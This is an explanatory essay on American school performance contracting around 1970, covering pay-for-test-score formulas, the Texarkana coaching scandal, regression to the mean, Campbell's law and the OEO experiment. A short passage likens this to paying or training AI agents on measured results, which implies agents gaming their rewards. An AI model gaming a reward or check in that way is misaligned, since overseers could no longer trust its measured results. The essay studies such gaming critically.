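# What early performance contracting in schools predicts about paying AI systems for measured outcomes

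## What was performance contracting in schools, and how did it pay?

American public schools tried performance contracting between 1969 and the early 1970s. A district hired an outside contractor, usually a private firm, to teach reading or mathematics to a selected group of pupils, and based its pay on how much those pupils' test scores rose. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, an overview for the policy research institute RAND, counted nearly 100 districts that had used it. They stressed that this form of contract left the teaching method open, so two contractors on similar terms could run very different classrooms.

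Albert Shanker led New York City's teachers' union and wanted performance contracting dropped. In the Shanker Institute's *Performance Contracting* (1971), a newspaper column from that January, he imagined a company that collects $100 for each pupil who makes a year's progress in reading within one semester, and nothing for a pupil who falls short. The company in effect promises progress "or your money back." In two cases, he noted, the contractor was a teachers' organisation.

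Districts had bought school meals, bus services and building maintenance on contract for years. In the classroom, a district normally buys resources, such as a teacher's time, textbooks and a room. If the children learn little, the district has still spent the money. A performance contract moves that risk to the contractor. This appeals to a district that thinks the contractor knows something about teaching that its own staff do not. The contract depends on the two sides agreeing on a measure of learning, because the district pays for results on that measure.

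### The accountability movement and the first contracts

The contracts rested on the idea of "accountability." *Risky Business* (Richards, Shore and Sawicky 1996), a later study of the private management of schools, traces the use of this idea in education to early twentieth-century theories of factory management. On this view, a school makes a product that can be measured accurately, and material incentives will produce more of it at lower cost. The book distinguishes this view from the truism that public employees should answer for their work. Someone can accept the truism and still doubt that a test adequately measures what a school produces.

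By the late 1960s the public was receptive to the idea. Voters were turning down school taxes. In Michigan, only 61 of the first 120 local school tax votes of 1968 passed. The sociologist James Coleman, who led a large federal survey, had reported in 1966 that spending, buildings and class sizes were surprisingly weakly related to pupils' achievement. In March 1970 President Nixon told Congress that school administrators and teachers were responsible for their performance and should be judged by results.

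Leon Lessinger, an associate commissioner in the US Office of Education, complained that a school system could state the cost of keeping a child in class for a year with a textbook and a teacher, but not the cost of raising that child's reading level by a year. He proposed a procedure he called "educational engineering," in which a district would specify the result it wanted, invite firms to compete for the contract, let the winner choose the method, and penalize the firm if it did not achieve the result. If the programme worked, the district would take over running it.

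The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, reviewed the largest set of these contracts in 1973. GAO's *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment* dates the first American uses in public schools to the autumn of 1969, in Portland, Oregon, and Texarkana, Arkansas. Portland's five programmes were very small, ran on local money and attracted little publicity. The Texarkana project was better known. *Washington Report* (1969) announced it that September as a dropout-prevention project under a private contractor, with an initial federal grant of $270,000. The start had been delayed because one of the participating Texas districts first had to replace its desegregation plan with an approved one.

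The Texarkana contractor, Dorsett Educational Systems, took on about 400 pupils and guaranteed each a gain of one grade level. Early reports in 1970 were glowing, and the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal anti-poverty agency, cited that success when it launched a national experiment for the 1970–71 school year. The reports later proved questionable because the firm had taught to the tests. The OEO experiment involved six firms in 18 districts and cost about $6 million, according to GAO. Texarkana made performance contracting famous, but the OEO contracts show most exactly how firms were paid.

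Most contractors relied on computers or on programmed instruction, in which a pupil works alone through a sequence of small steps and checks each answer before moving on. Many contractors were paid a piece rate and also paid one to their pupils, some of whom were nine years old. The Shanker Institute column lists trading stamps, transistor radios and television sets among the prizes. In some Michigan projects, pupils earned paper "skins" worth two cents each, which they could exchange for cash or spend in a reward room on games and refreshments.

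### From test answers to a gain score

All the contracts used pupils' scores on standardised tests as the starting point for calculating payment. These tests have the same questions, time limits and scoring rules wherever pupils sit them. The publisher first tries each test on a nationally representative sample of pupils in a grade, and their results become the norm for judging later scores.

The norm lets a school convert a count of right answers into a *grade equivalent*, the school grade whose average pupil would earn that score. On an invented reading test, the average pupil gets 30 questions right at the start of grade four and 40 at the start of grade five. A pupil with 35 right has a grade equivalent of 4.5, halfway through grade four. Each question is therefore worth 0.1 of a grade, which matters when payment depends on grade equivalents.

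Pupils took a *pretest* at the start of the year and a *posttest* at the end. The difference is the *gain score*, so a child who goes from 4.5 to 5.4 has gained 0.9. According to GAO, the seventh-graders in the OEO contractors' classes averaged 4.5 in reading on the pretest, about two and a half grades behind the norm. They had gained roughly three and a half grades in six years of school, or a little under 0.6 a year. Some contractors guaranteed these children a gain of 1.5 grades in a single year.

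A gain score is less reliable than either of the two test scores behind it, because it carries the errors of both. A child who slept badly before the pretest and guessed well on the posttest shows a gain without having learned anything. In *A Guide to Educational Performance Contracting*, RAND's technical advice to school districts, Haggart, Sumner and Harsh (1972) warned that the shorter a programme is, the less likely anyone is to observe achievement. They preferred a series of measurements over time to the single pretest and posttest that most of the contracts used.

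Children learn in ordinary classrooms too, so even a perfectly accurate gain does not show how much the contractor contributed. To measure that, an evaluator needs a *control group* of similar pupils who get the usual teaching and sit the same tests. If both groups gain 0.9, the contractor has added nothing. OEO used control groups to judge its experiment, but not to set the firms' pay. A firm's pay depended on its pupils' whole gain, including whatever they would have learned anyway, and the guaranteed minimum was the only allowance for this.

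A test can also mislead because it only samples a skill. Suppose five questions on the invented reading test ask for the meanings of five particular words. A teacher who knows this can drill those words in an afternoon, and a pupil who would have missed all five questions gains half a grade. The score suggests half a year's progress in reading, but the pupil has only learned five words. This is *teaching to the test*, which means aiming instruction at the items or format of a particular test instead of the skill it samples. *Gaming* is the broader term for raising a measure in any way without a matching rise in what it is meant to measure. It would include easing weak pupils out of the class before the posttest, which involves no teaching.

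### The pay formula in the federal contracts

Under OEO's contracts, up to 75 percent of a firm's possible earnings depended on students' gains between a standardised pretest and posttest. The other 25 percent depended on five interim tests during the year.

For the larger part, each firm guaranteed a minimum gain in each subject and grade. Call the minimum *m*, the base payment *B*, the payment for each extra tenth of a grade *u*, and the pupil's actual gain *g*. Then, for one pupil in one subject:

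- if *g* is below *m*, the firm earns nothing;
- if *g* is at least *m*, the firm earns *B* + *u* × (*g* − *m*) / 0.1.

GAO works through the terms of a contractor it calls firm E, which had a $252,000 contract with one district. Up to $189,000 of that could come from pretest-to-posttest gains. In the secondary grades firm E guaranteed 1.5 grades, with a base payment of $82.50 and $15 for each further tenth. Three pupils illustrate the result:

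| Reading gain | Mathematics gain | Pay for reading | Pay for mathematics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | $82.50 | $0 | $82.50 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | $157.50 | $127.50 | $285.00 |

As the top row shows, a firm earned nothing for a child who gained a full grade in reading, even though similar children had been gaining little more than half a grade a year. The firms had accepted these severe terms. Donald Rumsfeld, then OEO's director, said in September 1970 that contractors would make a profit only if pupils gained 1.6 grades, nearly four times the usual figure in schools serving poor neighbourhoods.

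Some firms guaranteed as little as 0.5 in certain elementary grades, some guaranteed 1.5 in grades seven to nine, and two guaranteed 1.0 throughout. Prices also varied. Under another contract in GAO's review, the firm was paid $81 for reaching a minimum of 1.0 and $8.25 for each tenth beyond it.

The interim tests covered each firm's own curriculum, and the contracts called for questions from a pool that the firm supplied. The firm earned a fixed sum for each test on which a pupil scored 75 percent or more, no matter how much more, and nothing for a lower score. One firm earned $10.50 per test passed, or $52.50 for a pupil who passed all five in a subject.

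### What the formula made profitable

Midway through the year, firm E might have one pupil on course to gain 1.4 grades in reading and another on course to gain 0.2. The firm would earn $82.50 if extra help raised the first pupil's gain by a tenth of a grade, to 1.5, but nothing if it raised the second pupil's gain by a whole grade, to 1.2. A firm trying to maximise its pay will spend its best teacher's time on the pupil near the threshold, even though the programme was meant to help the children furthest from it.

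Above the minimum gain, firm E's terms could pay more when the same total learning was concentrated in fewer pupils. GAO points out that the contracts capped what a firm could earn from all pupils together but not what it could earn from any one of them. Two children who each gain 1.5 grades in reading earn firm E $165, while one child who gains 3.0 and a classmate who gains nothing earn it $307.50, nearly twice as much. This difference came from firm E's particular rates rather than from performance contracting itself. On the terms with a minimum of 1.0, two pupils who gain 1.0 each earn $162 and one who gains 2.0 earns $163.50, so that firm had almost no reason to prefer one large gain to two smaller ones. However, the tenth of a grade that brought a pupil up to the minimum still earned the firm $81, compared with $8.25 for each tenth after that.

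To exploit any of this, a firm had to know which pupils were near the line. The interim tests gave it some idea, though not in grade equivalents. The arithmetic clearly shows the incentive, but it doesn't show how far firms acted on it.

The formula also paid the same whether a gain came from a low pretest or a high posttest, and a low pretest was much easier to produce. Suppose a pupil scores 5.0 on the pretest and 6.4 on the posttest. The gain is 1.4 and firm E earns nothing. If the same pupil scores 4.9 on the pretest, the gain is 1.5 and firm E earns $82.50. On the invented test above, one more wrong answer in September would lower the pretest score by that much.

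GAO noticed a mild form of this in the test schedule. The contracts allowed the pretest up to ten days after classes began, and any teaching in those days might raise pupils' starting scores and so reduce the firm's fee. The firm also earned nothing for what pupils learned after the posttest. A contractor that wanted only to maximise its fee would have taught hard between the two tests and made little effort before or after them, and it could have done so without dishonesty.

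Chance errors in the tests also affected what firms were paid, because a firm lost nothing when a pupil went backwards. If two pupils each truly gained 1.0 in reading, firm E would earn nothing under accurate tests. If the tests overstated one gain by 0.5 and understated the other by the same amount, the measured gains would be 1.5 and 0.5. The average would still be right, but the firm would collect $82.50. If both pupils had truly gained 1.5, the same errors would cost the firm $7.50 across the pair. Imprecise tests therefore helped firms most where the teaching had fallen short of the guarantee.

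### A refund instead of a piece rate

RAND's *Case Studies in Educational Performance Contracting* describes the contract in Gary, Indiana, as the most innovative and most publicized of the performance contracts. Behavioral Research Laboratories, a publisher of teaching materials, was to run the entire curriculum of Banneker, an inner-city elementary school, for three years, with a fourth year for transition. The company charged a yearly fee for each pupil and promised to refund it for any child still below national norms after three years.

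These terms removed some of the temptations in the OEO formula. The refund depended on where a child finished, so the company gained nothing from a low pretest score, and three years was long enough to distinguish real learning from noise. But payment still hinged on a single cutoff, and in one way this was worse than before. The company owed the same refund for a child who started far behind and made excellent progress without reaching the norm as for one who learned nothing, while children who started well above the norm were safe income. The district also had to pay first and recover its money afterwards, so the guarantee depended on the company being able and willing to repay it.

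An *AI agent* is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as repairing software or settling a customer's complaint. Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the program attempts tasks repeatedly, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a grade, called the *training reward*, and the training process makes highly graded behaviour more likely. The school contracts are a useful comparison because a district could not directly observe a child's reading improve, so it paid for test scores. A developer or customer who cannot follow everything an agent does likewise bases training reward or payment on a measured result.

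## How were scores raised without more learning, and who found out?

The Texarkana project aimed to keep pupils from dropping out of school, and the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) supplied most of the money. It takes years to learn whether a pupil will finish school, and a district cannot wait that long to settle a contractor's fee. Dorsett Educational Systems' pay therefore depended on how far each pupil's achievement gain exceeded the guaranteed one grade, which a test could show by the summer, so from the start the firm had more reason to care about that test than about dropouts.

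Dorsett brought teaching machines into the schools and gave its pupils individual lessons. By early 1970 the project had a reputation for success, although pupils hadn't yet taken the test that would decide the firm's pay. On April 27, 1970, before that test and the end of the Texarkana school year, OEO advertised for firms to take part in its own national experiment.

An outside evaluator found that Dorsett, the contractor, had taught pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, took the case from Robert Stake's 1971 article on the hazards of testing under performance contracts. Neither Campbell nor GAO records how the evaluator caught the firm, how many questions or pupils the coaching involved, or what the district finally paid.

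A few more right answers could have been enough to meet Dorsett's guarantee of a one-grade gain. On the invented reading test described earlier, a child who would have gained 0.6 of a grade in an ordinary year needs only four more to reach it.

The coached pupils may still have learned other things. Carpenter (1971), in *An Evaluation of Performance Contracting for HEW*, reviewed eight programmes, including Texarkana, and thought that pupils in the contractors' classrooms seemed more self-reliant, mature and interested in learning than those in regular classrooms. That may well be right, but the district had agreed to pay for a measured gain in achievement, and once pupils had learned the answers, nobody could work out the real gain from their scores.

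### The contractor's defence

Dorsett argued that it had done what it agreed to do, since the contract defined success as a higher score on one particular test and it had produced higher scores. Campbell recognised this as *operationalism*, the philosophical position that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. If "reading achievement" is just the score on the agreed test, then raising the score raises achievement, however the contractor does it. Campbell reports that most people still thought the firm's conduct scandalous.

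The defence is stronger than it sounds, because the district had chosen to pay for scores and left the method to the contractor. It would have paid nothing to a firm whose pupils read more widely and happily but scored no better. A firm working under those terms could fairly question whether it had broken any rule.

But the defence fails even on the contract's own terms, because Dorsett had guaranteed a gain of one grade and supplied right answers instead. A grade equivalent compares a pupil's score with those of the children whose results set the publisher's norms, and those children hadn't learned the answers in advance. A coached pupil who gets as many questions right as they did will still get the same grade equivalent from the publisher's table, but the comparison is no longer valid.

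The smaller the sample a test uses, the larger the error. Suppose pupils should know 1,000 words by the end of a grade, and a test covers 50 of them, picked at random. A pupil who knows 600 of the words will get about 30 right, and a teacher can estimate from that score that he knows 600. Now a contractor teaches the pupil ten of the 20 test words he would have missed. His score rises to 40 and the estimate rises by 200 words to 800, but he has learned only ten words and knows 610.

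Campbell noted that people were still arguing about a milder practice, drilling pupils on similar questions from other tests. The same example suggests why the argument was hard to settle. If the contractor drills a different random sample of 50 words from the list, the pupil learns about 20 new ones. On average, just one of those will be among the words he would have missed on the payment test, which sets the contractor's pay. His estimated vocabulary then rises by 20 words, the same number he learned, so the drilling doesn't falsify his score. Drilling starts to falsify scores when the two tests share more than their subject, such as a question format that pupils can practise or items that one publisher has reused in both.

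In a later book on education, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a research group in Washington, warns that teaching to a test can produce very large biases in scores. It rejects as baseless the argument, often made in defense of the practice, that the test covers worthwhile things. The vocabulary example supports this warning, because the score overstated the pupil's progress by 190 words even though every word on the test was worth knowing.

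Teachers should still take account of what a test covers. In Norfolk, Virginia, a contractor's teachers concentrated on vocabulary and word recognition, while the tests mainly measured comprehension. RAND attributed the disappointing results partly to this mismatch and suggested more work on comprehension. Hardly anyone would object to that change, even though the test prompted it, because a child who learns to follow one unfamiliar passage can usually follow others, which isn't true of memorising an answer.

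### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who studied how to tell whether public programmes work, used Texarkana as a "very clear-cut illustration" of a general claim now called *Campbell's law*. The law is that when people use a number to make decisions, they gain reasons to tamper with it, and those reasons make the number less accurate and distort the activity it is supposed to track. Both effects get worse as people use the number more.

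The two effects don't always occur together, as Campbell's example of police departments judged by their *clearance rate*, the proportion of crimes they solve, shows. A department can improve the rate by not recording complaints until it has solved them, which distorts the statistics but leaves police work much as it was. The police can also help a burglar get a lighter sentence if he confesses to a string of old unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed. This makes both the statistics and the sentence wrong. Texarkana had both problems, since the coaching made the scores worthless as evidence and took up lessons that the pupils could have spent learning to read.

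Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence, but that they lost this value when the score became the aim. A test's good record in ordinary schools is therefore a poor guide to how well it will measure learning under a contract. A district could make even the best available test unreliable by basing payment on its scores.

Campbell offered his law as a pessimistic generalisation, "at least for the U.S. scene," and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Many of his examples are cases where corruption had already come to light, so they can't show how often heavily used measures remain uncorrupted. His best comparison is between Chicago's vote counts and its census figures. Officials took elaborate precautions with the vote count and very few with the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they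 were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently.

One of Campbell's own examples also counts against a strict reading of his law. He described the government's cost-of-living index as relatively immune to distortion, even though it was already a recognised tool for making decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out why. The law is therefore better read as a warning that pressure can distort a measure than as a prediction that every measure will be distorted. The amount of distortion also depends on who produces the measure and who can check it.

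### Low starting scores

Texarkana's false gains required misconduct, but *regression to the mean* can produce false gains even when everyone behaves properly. This is the tendency of people with an extreme result on one occasion to get a less extreme one on the next.

Luck affects every test score, so a school that picks its lowest scorers will get mostly weak readers, but also some better readers who were ill or guessed badly. When the group takes another test, that bad luck does not carry over, and the group's average score goes up.

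The expected rise depends on the test's *reliability*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pupils and not from chance. Suppose the average for all pupils is 5.0, the pupils chosen for a programme average 3.5, and the reliability is 0.8. With no teaching at all, their expected average on a second test is:

5.0 + 0.8 × (3.5 − 5.0) = 3.8

The group started 1.5 grades below the average. A fifth of that gap, or 0.3 grades, was bad luck that disappears on the second test, so scores rise by 0.3 grades without any learning. This false gain would halve to 0.15 grades if the test's reliability were 0.9 instead of 0.8, and would double to 0.6 grades if the chosen pupils were twice as far behind and reliability stayed at 0.8.

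The false gain is added to ordinary progress, which was a little under 0.6 of a grade a year for children like those in the OEO classes. If the contractor added nothing and regression added 0.3, the average gain would be nearly 0.9 of a grade, close to a one-grade guarantee. A control group chosen in the same way would show the same false gain, but the firms' pay did not depend on control groups.

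Campbell reports only rumours that anyone exploited this on purpose, by limiting a programme to the pupils who scored lowest on the pretest. GAO found that OEO took the weakest schools in each district and the weakest pupils in those schools, but the schools were supposed to choose the pupils before the pretest, which may have kept the effect small. If a school chose them by an earlier test, most of the effect of bad luck on that test would have disappeared by the pretest, making the pretest a fair starting point. The danger is greatest when the same test is used to choose the pupils and to measure where they began.

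Regression is also a reason to be careful with success stories. Martz (1974) interviewed some fifty educators for *A Study of the Effects of Performance Contracting in Michigan* and concluded that pupils once labelled as failures or as mentally handicapped had gained between one and four grades in reading in a single year. Some of them may have made remarkable progress, but a four-grade gain is most likely for a child who was unlucky on the first test and lucky on the second, and looking for the most striking cases will tend to turn up those children.

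A contractor could also profit from a pretest that went badly. Campbell again reports only rumours that some programmes gave the pretest in a way designed to keep scores down. OEO's firms had little opportunity to do that because a separate testing contractor ran the pretests, but many of the pretests still went badly.

GAO found that in ten of the 18 districts, the monitors who oversaw testing reported conditions that could have made some pretest results invalid. In one district, most grades had "mass confusion" and widespread cheating, and the pupils had to retake the test in October. In another, some pupils marked answers at random and others slept through much of the test or pestered their neighbours, but nobody retested these pupils. The monitor there said he could verify that the scores existed but could not certify that they measured what each pupil could do.

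Another problem with the payment tests was that pupils in the same room had different tests with different time limits, and more than one examiner might be speaking at once. This happened because OEO used three tests in most grades and randomly assigned a third of the pupils to each.

By the spring the monitors found conditions much improved, and that alone could have raised the gains. Suppose the invented reading test has 60 questions with four choices each, so a pupil who guesses blindly gets about 15 right. If every question is worth 0.1 of a grade all the way down the scale, that score is a grade equivalent of 2.5. A pupil who already reads at 4.5, but guesses on the first test and makes an effort in the spring, will show a gain of two full grades. Firm E, whose terms GAO used as its example, would have earned $157.50 for that gain.

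Nobody knows how often something like this happened. The test publishers insisted on standard conditions but gave no information about how far poor conditions would shift a score. Some of the errors would also have hurt the firms. A pupil who copied answers in the pretest began with too high a score, and a few pupils took the pretest so late, some in January 1971, that they had only a few months to show a gain.

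The payment tests for first and second graders had a different problem. They could not register a grade equivalent below 0.6, and many first graders and some second graders started at this minimum, or *floor*. The firms complained, with some reason, that many of these children's true level was lower, and that a child who rose from 0.2 to 0.6 would appear to have learned nothing.

To remedy this, OEO assigned lower starting scores to children at the floor, 0.2 for first graders and 0.3 for second graders, which added 0.4 and 0.3 to their gains. Suppose a first grader scored 0.6 in the autumn and 1.2 in the spring. OEO would count the gain of 0.6 as 1.0. Under a contract with a minimum gain of 1.0 and a base payment of $81, the firm would then earn $81 instead of nothing, even though the child's test results had not changed.

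GAO called the adjustment arbitrary, and it was bound to be, because it applied a single figure to children at the floor who presumably differed from one another. The figure was too generous for some and too harsh for others. Still, OEO and the firms settled on it openly. OEO proposed the change in June 1971 and refused to release the payment results to any firm that had not signed, so the firms could not hold out for a figure that suited their own pupils' scores.

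### Tests the contractors wrote

Of the tests that determined their pay, the firms had the most direct influence over the five interim tests, which decided up to a quarter of it. To limit this influence, OEO planned to have each firm supply three times as many questions as it needed and explain how each one related to its curriculum. The testing contractor would check that the questions were fair and relevant. The project director in each district would then pick a third of them at random, so the firm would not know in advance which ones its pupils would face.

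There was no time to do any of this before the tests were due. The contracts differed on who would put the tests together. In practice the firms wrote the tests and gave them or helped give them, and OEO expected to pay about $200,000 extra for the work. When the testing contractor examined the tests, it judged most of them deficient. All but one of the firms made corrections that satisfied the contractor, but by then the pupils had already taken the uncorrected versions. One firm supplied almost no tests, and its teachers each made up their own.

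The firms did far better on these tests than on the standardised ones. According to GAO, they earned about $795,000 of a possible $1,093,000 from the interim tests, or 73 percent. From the standardised pretests and posttests they earned $1.1 million of a possible $3.3 million, or 33 percent, before OEO's adjustments. Only one firm, in one district, earned more than 43 percent of the possible pay on the standardised tests, and two firms each earned just 19 percent in one district.

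The 73 and 33 percent figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not the amount by which the firms inflated their own results. To earn the full amount from the standardised tests, a firm generally needed every pupil to gain 1.5 grades, more than twice what such children usually managed in a year. To earn the full amount from the interim tests, it needed every pupil to get 75 percent on material the class had just covered. Even an honest firm would probably have done better on the interim tests.

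Failure rates on the interim tests differed sharply between two districts. In one, pupils in grades seven to nine took 1,424 mathematics tests and failed 108 (7.6 percent). In the other, pupils in the same grades took 1,374 and failed 967 (just over 70 percent). OEO could not tell whether the first group had better teaching or easier tests, so the results were not much use for deciding how much payment a firm had earned.

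The second district also counts against the idea that the firms rigged these tests wherever they could. At one firm's rate of $10.50 for each test passed, 967 failures would have cost about $10,000, and a firm that wanted the money could have written easier questions. The firms had the opportunity to set themselves easy tests, but the evidence doesn't show how many took it. Tests of this kind, which compare pupils with a fixed standard rather than with each other, were also hard to write well. Haggart and colleagues set out methods for making the results more valid only in 1972, after the experiment had finished.

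### Test day

OEO tried to prevent another Texarkana. It had the publishers' names removed from the test booklets and had the firms' teaching materials checked for test questions. It was less successful at keeping the firms' staff away from the tests.

During the spring posttests, teachers employed by the firms were in test rooms in seven of the 18 districts. In one district they acted as examiners, and in another they sat in the rooms while pupils worked. In the other five, staff called them in to deal with unruly classes, and in one of these the teachers stayed to supervise the test. GAO does not accuse any of them of supplying answers, but they were in a position to help pupils, and their employers stood to earn more from higher scores.

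In two districts, the firms' elementary teachers promised pupils rewards for behaving well and working hard on the test. In one, they handed out candy at the classroom door or in the room, which disappointed the monitors. In the other, they also threatened to penalise children who misbehaved, until the monitor asked them to stop. In a separate incident, a teacher gave pupils as much time as they needed on a timed test and was replaced as test administrator the next day.

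Extra time invalidates the comparison with the publisher's norms. The candy is more debatable. These programmes had used prizes all year to get pupils to work, and a test gives a truer picture of what a child knows when she tries hard. But a gain is the difference between two scores. If pupils had no special reason to try in September and were offered a bag of candy in May, some of the gain will come from the candy. Measuring the gain accurately requires the same effort on both tests, which would have meant offering candy at both or at neither.

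### Watchdogs

Campbell paid particular attention to who had exposed the trouble. In Texarkana it was the outside evaluator, and in a later performance-contracting study the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog. He wanted social scientists to study how such discoveries come about and to build the features that led to them into future programmes.

The people closest to a contract had little reason to look for problems. A contractor would lose its fee, a district that had hired a private firm would have to explain itself to parents, and OEO had already held Texarkana up as a success. Campbell calls a more general version of this problem the "overadvocacy trap." Administrators have to make exaggerated claims to get any new programme started. Even a good programme then falls short of what they promised, and they come to fear an evaluation that would show this.

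The teachers' unions were under no such pressure, because most of them wanted the contracts to fail. That made them willing to look closely but unreliable judges of what they saw, so their complaints were a good reason for someone else to investigate. In the Shanker Institute column of January 1971, for example, Albert Shanker complained that officials were announcing success almost as soon as the programmes began, so that performance contracting was "doomed to succeed." Texarkana had already shown that he was right to worry. But in the same passage he said that the contracts lacked adequate controls, without mentioning that OEO had set up control groups in its experiment.

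The testing contractor's monitors were better placed, because OEO paid the contractor its costs plus a fixed fee, so it earned the same whether the pupils' scores went up or down. Each monitor had to write a report answering eleven questions, including whether the tests had been secure and whether anything had endangered the results. The sleeping pupils, the candy and the visiting teachers are on record only because of those reports. But many of the reports lacked the detail GAO needed to judge how serious a problem had been.

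Monitors in a classroom could not have seen whether pupils had learned the answers the week before, or whether their scores had risen through regression to the mean. Someone had to compare the lessons with the test to detect coaching, and ask how the school had chosen its pupils to detect regression. GAO's auditors asked questions of that sort, visited eight of the 18 districts, and reviewed the contracts and the monitors' reports. But they did not publish their findings until 1973, and three of the six firms had already settled their accounts with OEO by the end of March that year.

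## What did the federal experiment of 1970–71 find?

OEO set up its experiment to learn whether private firms paid by results could teach poor children reading and mathematics better than their schools did. It assigned three districts to each of six firms. The 18 districts ranged from the Bronx and Philadelphia to Anchorage, Alaska, and Taft, Texas. In each district, the firm was to teach 100 pupils in each of grades one to three and seven to nine, or 75 per grade in the three smallest districts, for a total of a little over 10,000 children.

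The study covered about 27,000 pupils, and most of those the firms did not teach were there for comparison. The most important comparison was with the control groups, which were low-scoring pupils at other schools in the same districts. OEO also tested pupils in two other remedial programmes. Finally, it tested pupils who attended the schools where the firms taught but did not take the firms' reading and mathematics lessons, to see whether they benefited indirectly.

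OEO picked firms with different teaching methods to learn which methods worked, but that plan soon failed. GAO reported that the firms kept changing their methods during the year, that almost all of them ended up with similar core materials, and that no firm used exactly the same materials in all three of its districts.

### Protections against another Texarkana

OEO's main protection was to judge the programmes by a separate evaluation test, which the control groups also took, rather than by the payment tests. A firm that coached its pupils for the payment test would earn more, but its programme would look no better in the evaluation unless the two tests shared questions. Martz adds that pupils took the evaluation test first, so that practice on the payment test couldn't help them with it.

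Using two tests also makes it possible to detect cheating. If a firm's pupils gained 1.5 grades on the payment test but 0.6 on the evaluation test, the gap would be a reason to investigate. OEO had planned to include payment-test scores in its wider analysis, but it dropped most of the extra analysis during the year, partly because of cost overruns. GAO reports no comparison of the gains on the two tests, so OEO seems not to have used this check.

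The three payment tests caused confusion on pretest day, but they also made it harder for a firm to gain by drilling pupils in the answers. Only a random third of the pupils took each test, so a firm that got hold of one and drilled everybody would waste two-thirds of its effort. Drilling all three would take three times as long. First-graders had only one payment test, so their scores had no such protection.

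The firms' contracts stated that the testing contractor would check their teaching materials for test questions before classes began, but the testing contractor's own contract included no such duty. OEO then gave the job to its management support contractor, with extra pay, and added more checks during the year. Martz identifies this company as Education Turnkey Systems. Its president, Charles Blaschke, was an early promoter of performance contracting and had helped to design the Texarkana contract, so he was hardly a neutral choice to look for evidence that firms were cheating. Still, GAO describes no coaching in the OEO programmes like that in Texarkana.

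The independent testing contractor briefed its monitors for a day and sent them to the districts, where they trained the local examiners for a day. Its bid had left out the examiners' pay, which came to more than $200,000. The contractor's total bill rose from an estimated $614,000 to about $1.08 million, or roughly 35 cents for every dollar paid to the firms.

### The results

GAO reproduces the average gains on the evaluation test, in grade equivalents. First grade has no figures because its pretest, which measured readiness for school work, had no grade equivalents.

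| Grade | Reading: firms | Reading: control | Mathematics: firms | Mathematics: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The firms' pupils did better than the control groups in two of the ten comparisons, did worse in three and tied in five. The simple average of the reading gains over the five grades was 0.56 for both groups. In mathematics, it was 0.62 for the firms' pupils and 0.66 for the control groups. No average came close to the 1.5 grades that some firms had guaranteed.

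OEO also analysed the raw scores and found statistically significant differences, meaning ones too large to explain easily by chance, in four of the 12 combinations of grade and subject. It dismissed them because none exceeded half a grade, which it considered the smallest difference that mattered in education.

Half a grade was a very demanding standard. The control groups gained about 0.6 of a grade on average, so a firm would have had to nearly double the usual rate of progress to meet it. Raising the annual gain from 0.6 to 0.9 would have been a fine achievement, but OEO would have counted it as no difference. The standard didn't affect the verdict much, though. The firms' biggest lead in the table is 0.1, so they would also have failed a standard of a quarter of a grade.

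In June 1972 OEO concluded that the firms "did not perform significantly better than the more traditional school systems." It said the experiment had succeeded as a source of information but failed to help poor children. Albert Shanker had predicted in the Shanker Institute column that the contracts were "doomed to succeed," and he was wrong. OEO had promoted the idea and paid for the trial, so it deserves some credit for announcing that it failed.

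Opinions of the experiment differed. Ellis Page, an education researcher whom OEO quoted in its defence, called it possibly the most impressive ever conducted in education. Two of the critics in Martz's account, Donald Goldenbaum and James Mecklenburger, thought OEO had mishandled it by acting hastily, expecting a panacea and analysing the data carelessly. GAO held that the question of whether the firms were any good "remains unanswered."

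### Unequal groups

OEO originally planned to assign schools within a district at random to a firm or to the control group, and then to choose pupils at random within each school. Random selection would have made the groups similar apart from chance differences. Instead, OEO gave the firms the weakest schools and looked for similar schools to use as controls, so the controls were usually stronger.

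GAO counted 212 comparisons of pretest scores, one for each grade, subject and district with enough data. The control group started ahead in 119 of them and the firm's group in 18, so the two groups differed at the start in 64 percent of the comparisons. The gap was larger for older students. In reading, it rose from 0.1 of a grade level in second grade to 0.5 in seventh and 0.8 in eighth and ninth. The racial make-up of the two groups also differed in at least seven districts.

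Children who are further ahead usually learn faster, so this mismatch made the firms look worse than they were. The pretest scores allow a rough estimate of how much worse. The firms' eighth-graders started the year at 4.8 in reading. If they had begun first grade at 1.0, they had gained 3.8 grades in seven years, or 0.54 a year. The control pupils started at 5.6, which works out to 0.66 a year. Even with equally good teaching, the control group might have been expected to gain about 0.1 grades more than the firms' pupils, which matches the actual difference.

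The same calculation for seventh grade gives the control group a head start of 0.08. Adjusting for it would raise the firms' lead in reading from 0.1 to nearly 0.2. The estimate is crude because it assumes that children keep learning at their old rate, but it suggests how large the bias was. A bias of that size could easily have hidden a small advantage for the firms, but not an advantage of half a grade.

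A statistician might try to fix the problem by comparing only pupils who had the same pretest score, but regression to the mean gets in the way. Take two eighth-graders who both score 5.2, one from a firm's class that averages 4.8 and one from a control class that averages 5.6. Each is likely to score closer to his or her own group's average next time. If the test's reliability within each group is 0.8, their expected scores on a second test are:

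- firm's pupil: 4.8 + 0.8 × (5.2 − 4.8) = 5.12
- control pupil: 5.6 + 0.8 × (5.2 − 5.6) = 5.28

The control pupil ends up 0.16 ahead even though neither pupil has learned anything, so matching on test scores removes only part of the bias against the firms.

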